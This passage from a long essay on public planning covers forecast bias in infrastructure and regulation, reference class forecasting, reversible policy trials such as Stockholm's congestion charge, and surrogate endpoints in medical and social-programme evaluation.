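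The traffic forecast can now be scored, because passengers came to London whether or not there was a new airport. But there is no way to score the commission's main conclusion, that Cublington would serve the country better than Foulness, because the government built neither airport and would never have built both.

### Error in both directions and error in one

One bad traffic forecast is weak evidence about forecasting in general, so auditors collect many projects and divide each result by its estimate. This lets them separate random error from bias. Suppose planners estimate that five railways will cost 100 each, and the actual costs are 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130. The individual errors are large, but they are random and average to zero. If the costs are instead 110, 125, 140, 155 and 170, the spread is the same, but the estimates are too low by an average of 40. Adding 40 to every estimate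 would remove this bias but not the spread, so any single estimate could still be wrong by 30.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, assembled 2,062 public investment projects, which they describe as the largest collection of its kind. If the errors were random, about as many projects would come in under their estimates as over them. They found that costs tended to exceed the estimates while benefits tended to fall short. The averages differ a great deal between types of project:

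| Type | Actual cost, % of estimate | First-year benefit, % of estimate | Implied overstatement of the benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 196 | 89 | 120% |
| Railways | 140 | 66 | 112% |
| Roads | 124 | 96 | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is rough, because the cost and benefit averages come from partly different sets of projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 per cent. Dams and railways fit that range, but roads, by far the largest group in their collection, fall well below it.

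Cost-benefit analysis can rank different kinds of project in the wrong order, because average overestimates are larger for some kinds than for others, as the table shows. If every estimate were twice as high as it should be, the best plan would still rank first, and analysts wouldn't need exact figures to identify it. But suppose that they give a railway a benefit-cost ratio of 2.0 and a road a ratio of 1.5. If both turn out like the average project of their type, the railway's true ratio is 0.94 and the road's is 1.16. The ranking reverses, and the railway costs more than it is worth.

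The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate the auditor starts from. If a city approves a railway at an estimated cost of 100, then adds two stations and pays 140, part of the extra 40 paid for stations that the first estimate didn't cover. The benefits in the table cover only the first year of operation. A new railway may need several years to attract its passengers, so first-year figures can make the forecast look worse than it was. A road that is busy in its first year may have emptied the shops of a nearby town by its twentieth. Researchers have followed some social programmes for that long, but an audit that stops after one year can't test forecasts of such late effects.

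Cost forecasts for regulations tend to err in the opposite direction. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared official forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and safety at work. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only 3. In a 1999 version covering 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated error range or within 25 per cent of the forecast.

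The most widely credited explanation, according to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), is that firms find cheaper ways to comply than expected. This fits the American limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations. Analysts assumed that smoke-cleaning equipment would remove 80 to 85 per cent of the gas, but it removed about 95 per cent.

But innovation explains only part of the pattern. Harrington and colleagues separated the cost of each unit of pollution removed from the number of units. For the two main federal agencies, estimates of the unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. Estimates of the total cost were often too high because the rule removed less pollution than planned. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many didn't fully comply.

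Harrington and colleagues also give a hypothetical rule that shows how a correct total can hide several mistakes. An agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, $20 million in all, and to cut emissions by 7,500 units. In fact 200 plants spend $100,000 each, so the total cost is still $20 million, but emissions fall by only 5,000 units because the plants were cleaner to begin with. An auditor who checked only the total cost would praise a forecast that was wrong about the number of plants, the cost per plant and the benefit to the public.

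Even the later figures contain some guesswork because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, they too depend on a counterfactual. Railway deregulation and other changes cut American sulphur dioxide emissions by about two million tons, a reduction the forecasters had not foreseen. An auditor has to estimate how much of the fall would have happened anyway before she can say what the pollution rule achieved.

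### Where the bias comes from

The difference between public works and regulations suggests that incentives matter. An agency that wants a dam and the contractor who hopes to build it both benefit from a low cost estimate, while a company facing a new rule benefits from a high one. The company supplies much of the data for the regulator's forecast, and it will complain loudly if the rule costs more than the regulator predicted.

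Some low estimates were deliberate. Harrington and colleagues cite Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges. Moses is said to have underestimated costs on purpose to get quick approval, then asked for more money once construction had started. They also cite Don Pickrell's study of eight American cities, which found that local officials had grossly overestimated how many people would use new railways. Pickrell blamed federal subsidies that favoured expensive projects over buses.

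Even when everybody is honest, random errors in estimates can turn into bias, because officials choose plans partly for their low estimates. Suppose that two designs for a bridge would each cost 100, and that an honest engineer is equally likely to estimate each at 80 or at 120. Neither estimate is biased. But a city that picks the design with the lower estimate will see an estimate of 80 three times out of four, and 120 only when both are high. The average estimate for the chosen design is therefore 90, and the average bridge overruns by 10. The effect is stronger when estimates are more uncertain, so it should be worst for unfamiliar projects, which are the hardest to forecast.

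Deliberate deception calls for penalties or independent reviewers, but neither would help the city whose engineer is honest. That city needs to expect the winning estimate to be too low and allow for that before it commits.

### Forecasts too vague to fail

All these comparisons require a forecast definite enough to be wrong, and many environmental forecasts are not. Since 1970 American agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement before major projects. In the 1980s Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 such statements against what happened. Few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were vague. For example, either a slight or a severe fall in the catch would confirm a forecast of "some effect on fish".

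Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian impact statements, published in 1991, covered only predictions that gave a testable quantity. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean the impact matched the prediction exactly. The predictions were less accurate where the damage proved worse than expected, which is where accurate warnings would have been most useful. Testable predictions may have come disproportionately from projects with better data, so Buckley's figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of vague ones.

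Planners can correct vagueness without waiting for any outcome. They can state what they expect to happen, by how much, where and by what date, and arrange for someone to measure it. For the river below a planned factory, they might predict that the number of trout will fall by 10 to 20 per cent within three years, and have the trout counted before construction starts. The count lets later planners learn from the prediction, though it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be right.

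### Learning from similar projects

The audits also suggest a remedy for bias, reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend as part of their reform of cost-benefit analysis. Planners first look at how similar projects turned out, before considering the details of their own. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people predict badly when they focus on the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases.

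The method has three steps. Planners choose a class of completed projects like their own, work out how far each departed from its estimate, and then adjust their own estimate according to how much risk they will accept. Suppose that a city expects a tramway to cost £200 million, and ten earlier tramways differed from their estimates by these percentages:

−5, 0, 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 60, 90, 150

Five of the ten stayed within 25 per cent of their estimates, so a budget of £250 million would give the city about an even chance of having enough. Eight stayed within 60 per cent, so £320 million would raise the chance to about 80 per cent. If the new tramway overruns as badly as the worst of the ten, it will cost £500 million. The planners have removed the average bias and can see the remaining spread, but they can't tell where their own project will fall within it.

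Britain's transport department adopted adjustments of this kind in 2004, and consultants soon used them to review a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had budgeted about £320 million, including an allowance for overruns. The consultants calculated that the promoters would need about £400 million to have an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. In 2014 the city opened a line made from parts of two planned routes, at a cost of £776 million. The consultants were right that the budget was too low, but their own figure was also far too low. The case doesn't refute the method, because the line that opened differed from the one they reviewed, and even a budget with an 80 per cent chance of holding should be exceeded one time in five.

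Checking whether four projects in five stay within their adjusted budgets requires dozens of finished projects, which is slow if each one takes ten years. A quicker test would be to calculate the adjustments from projects completed before, say, 2000 and apply them to the original estimates for projects completed later. If about 80 per cent of the later projects came in under their adjusted budgets, the method would have passed a test on projects that weren't used to develop it.

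In practice, planners can bring an estimate back towards the original figure by arguing for a smaller optimism bias allowance. *Cost and Commercial Viability*, an appraisal for the Airports Commission, put a new runway at Heathrow at £17.6 billion, after an earlier estimate of £18.6 billion. The figure included an allowance for "mitigated" optimism bias, meaning that analysts had reduced the allowance because they thought some of the risks were under control. They may be right, but the allowance exists to correct that kind of confidence, so someone without a stake in the project should judge whether the reduction is justified.

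### Are there any similar projects?

Rittel and Webber would object to the first step. Their seventh property of wicked problems is that each one is "essentially unique". They accept that two problems can share many features, but say that some further difference may always matter more. They warn a city planning a subway against copying San Francisco's, because the two cities' residents may live and commute differently.

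This is good advice against copying a design, but reference class forecasting uses only the size of other cities' mistakes. Each tramway in the list had its own peculiarities, such as an uncharted sewer or a bankrupt contractor, which partly caused the overruns. A planner who says her project is unique usually means that it won't have the others' troubles, but most of the planners in the reference class could have said the same.

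The objection is stronger when planners have to choose the reference class. The Maplin plan combined an airport with land reclamation, and it would have needed a motorway and a new town the size of Coventry. Each of these kinds of project has a different record, and a promoter can look for the most flattering one. A reviewer can limit this abuse by trying several plausible classes and reporting all the results. The choice of class doesn't matter if the project fails under all of them.

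The record can also mislead when conditions change greatly. In the 1971 debate the trade minister Michael Noble told the Commons that forecasts of air passengers had been "consistently underestimated", as Hansard records. A forecaster who trusted that record would have raised the Roskill Commission's figure of 56.6 million passengers, which was already 16.6 million too high. The 1973 oil crisis made flying more expensive, and the earlier record included nothing similar. Reference class forecasting depends on the future resembling the past in relevant ways, and nobody can confirm that from the past alone.

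There may be no usable record of late outcomes. An auditor can list the overruns of 200 urban roads, but not how each road changed its city over eighty years, because she would need to know how each city would have grown without it. Developers who train AI systems on forecasting questions have the same problem, since they can score only the questions that already have answers. Forecasters who predict construction costs well may also be good at predicting a road's effect on a city in 2080, but their record on costs is weak evidence that they are.

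When a forecast can't be trusted that far ahead, a government can still limit what it loses if the forecast is wrong. Needham calculates that Britain spent less than £25 million on the Maplin airport, including the cost of the Roskill Commission. The sum was small because ministers abandoned the airport before signing the £140 million contract to reclaim the land.

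## The view that changes should be small or reversible enough to test

Some theorists want planners to deliberately make projects easy to abandon cheaply, as Britain was able to abandon the Maplin airport. They accept that forecasts often fail, so they look for changes that people can try, check and, if necessary, undo. They reject Rittel and Webber's claim that every solution to a planning problem is a one-shot operation, because they think the number of attempts depends partly on how planners design the change.

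### One institution at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper made the political case for this approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued against thinkers from Plato to Marx who believed that history follows laws and that social science should use them to predict its course. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his main argument was that what people know affects what happens in society, and nobody can predict what people will know in the future, because anyone who could would know it already. So nobody can predict the future of society. This doesn't rule out every forecast, since planners can estimate a tramway's likely overrun without knowing about future inventions.

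Popper therefore opposed "Utopian" engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time. His examples, in a passage that leontrolski reproduces, include health insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. If such a plan goes wrong, "the damage is not very great". He also thought people could agree more easily on which evils to remove than on what an ideal society would be, since those who suffer can judge their own condition. This reasoning is less useful for deciding whether to build a freeway, because the commuter stuck in traffic and the family about to lose its home both have a complaint.

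Small changes also make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a government reforms its schools, courts and taxes in the same year and crime rises, nobody can tell which reform was responsible. Popper added that rebuilding a whole society causes so much hardship that its leaders get used to ignoring complaints, and so lose their best source of information about what has gone wrong.

Rittel and Webber used Popper's account of science to argue that planners, unlike scientists, have no right to be wrong. But Popper's own view of politics was that planners will be wrong, so they should make changes whose failure people can survive and correct.

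### Policy A, then Policy B

A small change works as a test only if someone checks its results. Campbell, a psychologist at Northwestern University, complained in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that most American social programmes ended without any evaluation that people could interpret. He blamed this largely on politics. Officials promoted each reform as if it were certain to work, so evidence that it had failed would have hurt them politically.

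Campbell proposed that officials commit to solving a problem rather than to one solution. A mayor would announce that street crime is serious, that the city will try Policy A for five years, and that it will move to Policy B if A brings no significant improvement. If A failed, she could admit it without losing her job. Campbell also gave mock advice to "trapped administrators" who needed good results whatever happened, telling them to collect testimonials from grateful clients and to start their reforms in the worst year they could find.

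A crackdown on speeding in Connecticut shows why officials who want a reform to look successful benefit from starting it after the worst year. After a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff began suspending the licences of speeding drivers. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and he credited the programme with saving 40 lives.

But deaths in Connecticut had gone up and down before the crackdown, and some earlier falls were almost as large. A better year is also likely to follow a record one whatever the governor does, because part of the record was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Campbell and the sociologist Laurence Ross therefore compared Connecticut with four similar states over nine years. Deaths fell in those states too in 1956, but over the next three years they fell more steadily in Connecticut. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown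 had some effect, though they did not endorse the governor's figure of 40. They also found that, as a side effect, more of the drivers who lost their licences kept driving without them.

This method of evaluation conflicts with Popper's advice to keep changes small. Campbell warned that a simple comparison of before and after can detect only abrupt and decisive changes. Suppose traffic deaths in a state vary by about 20 a year for no known reason. A crackdown that saves 60 lives a year from the start will stand out. If the state tightens enforcement slightly each year, saving 6 more lives each time, then after a decade it will also be saving 60 lives a year. But by then nobody will be able to separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of safer cars and better hospitals.

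A government can avoid this conflict by making a change small in the number of places it reaches but strong in each of them. Campbell described several ways to do so:

- In a pilot project, officials pair similar towns and draw lots to decide which town in each pair gets the programme.
- In a staged introduction, every town eventually gets it, but lots decide which go first, and the later ones serve as the comparison.
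- If officials must give a scarce benefit to the neediest, they can set a sharp cut-off on a scale of need and compare the people just above it with those just below.

The third method works because families one dollar under the income limit are much like families one dollar over it. If their later earnings differ sharply, the benefit is the likely reason. But the result applies only to families near the limit and may not hold for the very poor.

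These designs estimate what would have happened without the reform, which Rittel and Webber thought impossible for wicked problems. Governments have since made wide use of the strongest design, the randomised trial. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, a paper on American welfare reform, reports that support for randomised trials of social programmes grew enormously between 1970 and the early 2000s. Researchers at first believed that such trials had to be small and tightly controlled, but the welfare studies showed that they did not.

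Campbell's later idea of an "experimenting society" also included the kind of public argument Rittel favored. According to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, he wanted citizens outside the government to be able to challenge official analyses and propose their own experiments.

### Cheap mistakes

Campbell's designs suit programmes that a government can give to some towns and withhold from others. A new technology is harder to test this way because it spreads and other things come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology in its early days but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe how often later writers have cited this dilemma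 while neglecting his proposals for dealing with it.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design or restricted its use, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. Seventy years later the harm was obvious, but by then people had arranged their homes, jobs and shops around driving.

Collingridge thought better forecasting could not solve this, so he advised people to choose decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996) quotes his definition in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. A decision is highly "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon put it right. Planners can judge some of this from the design alone. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs: a long construction time, large units, heavy capital spending and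 dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Suppose a region expects to need more electricity. It can build one large power station over ten years for £5 billion, or ten small ones, two every two years, for £600 million each. The small stations cost £1 billion more in total, but if demand stops growing after four years, the region will have four working stations for £2.4 billion and can cancel the rest. With the large design, it will have an unfinished station and will probably spend the full £5 billion to complete it.

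Collingridge also noticed that a forecast can make itself come true. Planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. An auditor who compared the forecast with demand would then judge it accurate, although a lower forecast might also have come true.

Croy objects that Collingridge can't say how much flexibility is worth paying for. Flexible designs usually cost more, and the extra cost is justified only if the mistakes they guard against are serious enough. Judging how serious those mistakes would be requires a prediction, which Collingridge had ruled out. For example, nobody in 1908 could have said how much it would be worth to monitor the air for exhaust fumes.

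This objection refutes the claim that the more flexible design is always better, but planners can often manage with a rough prediction. In the example, the small stations save £2.6 billion if demand stops growing and waste £1 billion if it doesn't, so they are the better choice if the chance of a stop is above about 28 per cent. The region may be able to estimate that chance from how often similar demand forecasts for past projects were this wrong, without knowing why demand might stop growing. Croy himself recommends developing several designs at once and making sure that some are easy to correct.

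### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how to value flexibility when people can estimate the probabilities. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If more information will arrive later, developing now gives up the chance to use it, a loss that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called its option value.

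Suppose a city is considering a project with a 0.6 probability of gaining 10 and a 0.4 probability of losing 12. Building now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, so by a simple analysis the city should build. But suppose waiting a year would reduce the gain from 10 to 8 and reveal whether the project will succeed. The city would then build only if the project was going to succeed, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average. The table adds three variations.

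| Choice | If the project is good (0.6) | If it is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | +8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | +8 | −12 | 0 |
| Build a tenth now, learn the answer, then decide | +8.2 | −1.2 | 4.4 |
| Build now, and undo it for a total loss of 3 if it is bad | +10 | −3 | 4.8 |

In the third row, only building the project can reveal the answer, so the city learns nothing by waiting a year and loses 2 of the gain. It should either build now or drop the idea. A council that keeps postponing a decision "until we know more" should be able to say what it expects to learn and how.

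Building part of the project can sometimes provide the answer. Building a tenth risks only 1.2 and is worth almost as much as a year of free information. But this assumes that a tenth of the project behaves like the whole. One mile of a planned ten-mile freeway will carry little of the traffic the finished road would attract. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about new technologies, whose effects often become clear only after people use them widely and have come to rely on them.

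In the last row, the city builds at once but can undo the project fairly cheaply. With these numbers, that is worth exactly as much as waiting for the answer. If undoing the project cost any less, building at once would be better than waiting, even though the city would sometimes have to undo the project.

### Seven months in Stockholm

Stockholm ran such a trial of a congestion charge from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid between 10 and 20 kronor each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. On 17 September the city's voters decided whether to bring the charge back permanently.

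Before the trial, most voters opposed the charge. Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, reports that in December 2005 only 36 per cent intended to vote for it. In the referendum it won 53 per cent of the valid votes. By then voters could compare the forecasts with what they had seen on the streets during the seven-month trial, though the campaign may also have persuaded some people.

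The city's timing also made the results easier to interpret. It had added bus services in August 2005, four months before the charge, and car traffic barely changed that autumn, so the extra buses alone can't explain the fall in January. Most of the traffic came back when the charge stopped, and traffic fell again when the government reintroduced the charge in August 2007. A dry year or a rise in petrol prices might explain one fall, as in Connecticut, but is much less likely to explain a fall, a rise and a second fall that all match the dates of the charge.

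The trial was reversible, but the system cost about 1.9 billion kronor to set up and run through the first half of 2006. Seven months was too short to show whether the charge would change where people live or open shops. The trial also did not settle who should judge the result. Several surrounding municipalities held votes of their own, in which most voters opposed the charge, and the national government kept it anyway.

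### Taking down a freeway

A road is much harder to reverse than a charge for using one, as San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway shows. The elevated, double-deck freeway opened along the city's waterfront in 1959. It was supposed to continue to the Golden Gate Bridge, but the freeway revolt stopped it after little more than a mile. Many residents hated it, yet voters rejected a proposal to tear it down in 1986.

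On 17 October 1989 an earthquake damaged the freeway and the state closed it, which gave the city the trial its voters had rejected. Drivers found other routes, and the lasting gridlock that defenders of the road had predicted did not appear. The Board of Supervisors approved demolition by one vote in 1990, and work began the next year. Merchants in Chinatown, who had lost customers when the road closed, turned against Mayor Art Agnos for supporting the demolition, and he lost the 1991 election. The city finished the replacement boulevard about a decade later, and published accounts put its cost at around $50 million.

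The Embarcadero Freeway supports Rittel and Webber's claim that nobody can "easily" correct a freeway. Correcting it took more than thirty years, and happened only after an earthquake had ruined the road. Even so, it was easier to correct than most freeways, because it was unfinished and ran along the waterfront. Demolishing the Miami interchange would not bring back the neighbourhood that 10,000 people lost to it.

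### Pupils and police computers

Rittel and Webber warned that pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. A school can drop a curriculum that teaches reading badly, but that doesn't undo the effects on pupils who have already been taught with it.

Campbell would reply that the old curriculum also affects pupils as adults, and that often nobody has tested it either. A district that introduces a new curriculum everywhere takes the same risk as a trial, but with far more children. He defended the trials of the Salk polio vaccine in a similar way. Some children were injected with salt water instead, and the vaccine would have saved some of those who died. But there was too little vaccine that year, so most children had to go without it anyway. Comparing some of them with vaccinated children showed whether the vaccine worked.

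This is a good defence when a benefit is scarce, or when nobody knows which of two treatments is better. It would not justify giving children a curriculum that their teachers had good reason to think worse. It also answers only the complaint about harm. A trial can show after one year whether pupils read better, but it may take decades to find out what kind of adults they become.

Rittel and Webber also objected to the policy of small steps itself. They argued that every wicked problem is a symptom of some larger one, and warned that solving the smaller problem may make the larger one harder to solve. Suppose a police department computerises its records. Costs fall and the work gets easier, so the change would pass a trial. But the software is built around the department's existing structure, which makes any later reorganisation more expensive. The staff who control the new information may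 also resist losing that power. Rittel and Webber thought people tended to see problems at too low a level, and predicted that a police chief, if asked about his problems, would request better hardware.

This is a serious objection to Popper, who relied on small changes doing little damage. It is less serious for Collingridge, who asked how easily people could correct a decision, because a small step can be hard to reverse. He could tell the department to buy software it can reconfigure, or to sign a short contract. But someone in the department would still have to suspect that it might want to reorganise one day. If nobody suspects this, an evaluator will measure lower costs and recommend the system to other departments.

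### Which changes permit a trial

A useful trial has to reveal the effect people care about before they must decide whether to continue. They also need something to compare it with, and a way to stop before the damage becomes too great. Public policies vary widely on all of these:

| Change | What a trial can show | What stopping leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | Effect on traffic within weeks | The cost of the equipment |
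| Speeding crackdown | Effect on deaths over several years, given other states to compare | Some drivers without licences |
| New curriculum | Effect on test results in a year or two, and on adult life much later | Pupils who can't repeat their schooling |
| Software for police records | Effect on costs within months, but not on future reorganisation | Files and habits that depend on the system |
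| Urban freeway | Little, because a short stretch attracts different traffic | Lost homes, and people who depend on the road |

The size of a change is a poor guide to where it belongs in the table. Stockholm's charge affected a whole capital city but was fairly easy to stop, while demolishing a single house can't be undone. Some changes also can't start small because they work only if everyone makes them together. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, all drivers had to change sides at the same time.

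Urgency can rule out a trial as well. Genus and Stirling accept that Collingridge's preference for gradual change is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, where slow correction may itself be a serious mistake. A trial is also useless if the first failure leaves nobody able to try again, which some researchers fear could happen with highly capable AI systems.

For projects like the freeway, planners have to rely mostly on argument and forecasts, and on delay if waiting would teach them something. The curriculum is easier to test. A district can choose by lot which schools adopt it next September and have a fair comparison by the following summer. But if the district cares about the pupils' earnings at forty and can't wait more than thirty years to measure them, it needs a result from the first few years that predicts them.

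## The view that early measurements can stand for late outcomes

A trial of a heart drug may have to follow thousands of patients for years before enough of them die to show whether the drug saves lives. Medical researchers therefore often judge a treatment by something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call such a measurement a surrogate endpoint. Economists have since adapted the idea to job training and schooling.

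### A drug that passed the early test

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many premature beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors could reasonably hope that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to check. Its researchers recruited 2,309 patients, tried the two drugs and a third one on them, and managed to suppress the premature beats in 1,727. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

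| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. *Final report CAST study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

The trial included only patients whose premature heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so by the early measure the treatment had worked on all of them. Premature beats were also linked to sudden death. But they may only have been a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would then have left the damage as it was. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they did harm. The harm must have come from some other effect that the count of premature beats didn't reveal.

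In April 1989, four months before these results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice had published a criterion that rules out such measures. Other researchers were willing to use an early measurement if it correlated well enough with the outcome they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, asked for more. If a treatment has no effect on the true outcome, a test on the surrogate should find no effect, and if it does have one, the surrogate should be able to reveal it. He expressed the main requirement as an equation:

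λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

In this equation, λ is the death rate at time t, S is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once a doctor knows the record, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't change the estimated risk. The heart drugs failed this test, because if premature beats had captured everything the drugs did, patients taking them should have died less often than those on the placebo.

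Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how demanding the criterion is. Suppose researchers want to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. They have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without the diagnosis run almost no risk of dying from the disease. But the definition also has to be narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, screened and unscreened women die at the same rate. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

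He also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work for comparing two drugs that lower it, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) likewise require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predict its effect on the patient. A correlation among untreated patients can't establish this, so researchers need evidence from treatments.

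### Combining several measurements

A social programme usually affects people in more ways than any one measurement can capture. A smaller class may improve a child's arithmetic, reading and behaviour, and all three may affect her later earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. One is the new experiment, which records who received the programme and how they did early on. The other is a set of older records that contain the same early measurements and the late outcome, but needn't show who received any programme. The method has three steps:

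1. In the older records, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early results and background characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Use it to predict a late outcome for every person in the new experiment, in both the programme group and the comparison group.
3. Subtract the comparison group's average prediction from the programme group's.

In symbols, Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements, X the background characteristics, and W is 1 for people in the programme and 0 for the others. If the experimenters assign people at random, the index μ and the estimated effect τ are:

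μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated from the older records

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0], estimated from the experiment

The estimate equals the true average effect under two further assumptions. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and P indicates whether a person comes from the experiment or the older records.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, within the experiment | Among people with the same early results and background, those in the programme later do no better or worse than the others |
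| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | The old relation between early results and the late outcome still holds in the experiment |

Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to several measurements at once. It requires that the programme affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and that no hidden cause, such as good health, affect both those measurements and the outcome.

### Jobs that don't last

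Suppose a city tests a job programme and finds that 50 per cent of participants have work after 18 months, as do 40 per cent of the comparison group. In older records, people who had work at 18 months earned an average of £80,000 over the next ten years, and people without work earned £50,000. Predicted average earnings are 0.5 × £80,000 + 0.5 × £50,000 = £65,000 for the programme group and 0.4 × £80,000 + 0.6 × £50,000 = £62,000 for the comparison group, so the predicted effect is £3,000 per person.

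Now suppose the programme gets results by placing people in short contracts, and when these end, the workers earn no more than people who had no job. The table gives figures per 100 participants. In every row, half of them have work at 18 months, so the index always predicts a gain of 3.

| What the programme does | Lasting jobs | Short jobs | No job | Average later earnings | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
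| Adds ten lasting jobs | 50 | 0 | 50 | 65 | +3 |
| Adds ten short jobs | 40 | 10 | 50 | 62 | 0 |
| Adds ten short jobs, and diverts ten people from lasting ones | 30 | 20 | 50 | 59 | −3 |

In the last row, the programme improves the early measure and harms the people it was meant to help. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an online version, in which a change increases use of a service at first but makes people less likely to stay.

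The city could avoid the mistake by also recording whether each job was permanent. But someone would first have to suspect the problem, because the data available at 18 months would look the same in all three cases. Athey and colleagues prove that the data can't refute their assumptions when the experiment lacks late outcomes and the older records don't show who was treated. Until the late outcome arrives, an evaluator has to defend the assumptions by argument, as Rittel wanted planners to defend theirs.

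Even if all the jobs last, the earnings gap in the older records may overstate the effect of having a job. Healthy people find work more easily and also earn more later. If 12 of the gap of 30 is due to health, giving someone a job adds only 18, and the programme's true effect is 1.8. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) identifies another source of overestimation. If employers in the older records later paid for their workers' training, the index includes the resulting earnings in the effect of the first job. It will overstate the effect of a new programme whose participants get no such training.

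Comparability can also fail. If the new participants enter a recession in which having work at 18 months adds only 10 to later earnings, the effect is 1 instead of 3. An article on the World Bank's development blog describes a hypothetical evaluator who measures the early effects of job training in Guatemala but has to predict the late ones from Mexican social security records. The evaluator could not tell from the Guatemalan data whether the Mexican pattern applied there.

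### Predicting nine years from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested their method on an experiment whose late outcome was already known. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme called Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN). Riverside County told participants to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more weight on training. Researchers followed 5,445 people in Riverside for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

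Athey and colleagues tried to predict this figure without using the late results from Riverside. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then varied how many quarters of early results went into it. The table compares its predictions with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
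|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| True effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | |

After six quarters, the simple method would have overstated the effect by more than 80 per cent, because the programme's early gains later shrank. The index was off by only 0.3 points. It was similarly accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

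However, the outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, including the six already used in the index, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. Over the remaining 30 quarters, the true average effect works out to about 5.3 points and the prediction to about 5.0, so the method still does well. A more serious problem is deciding when to trust it. The predictions rose from 1.1 to 6.1 over the first six quarters, and an evaluator at the time could not have known that they were about to level off.

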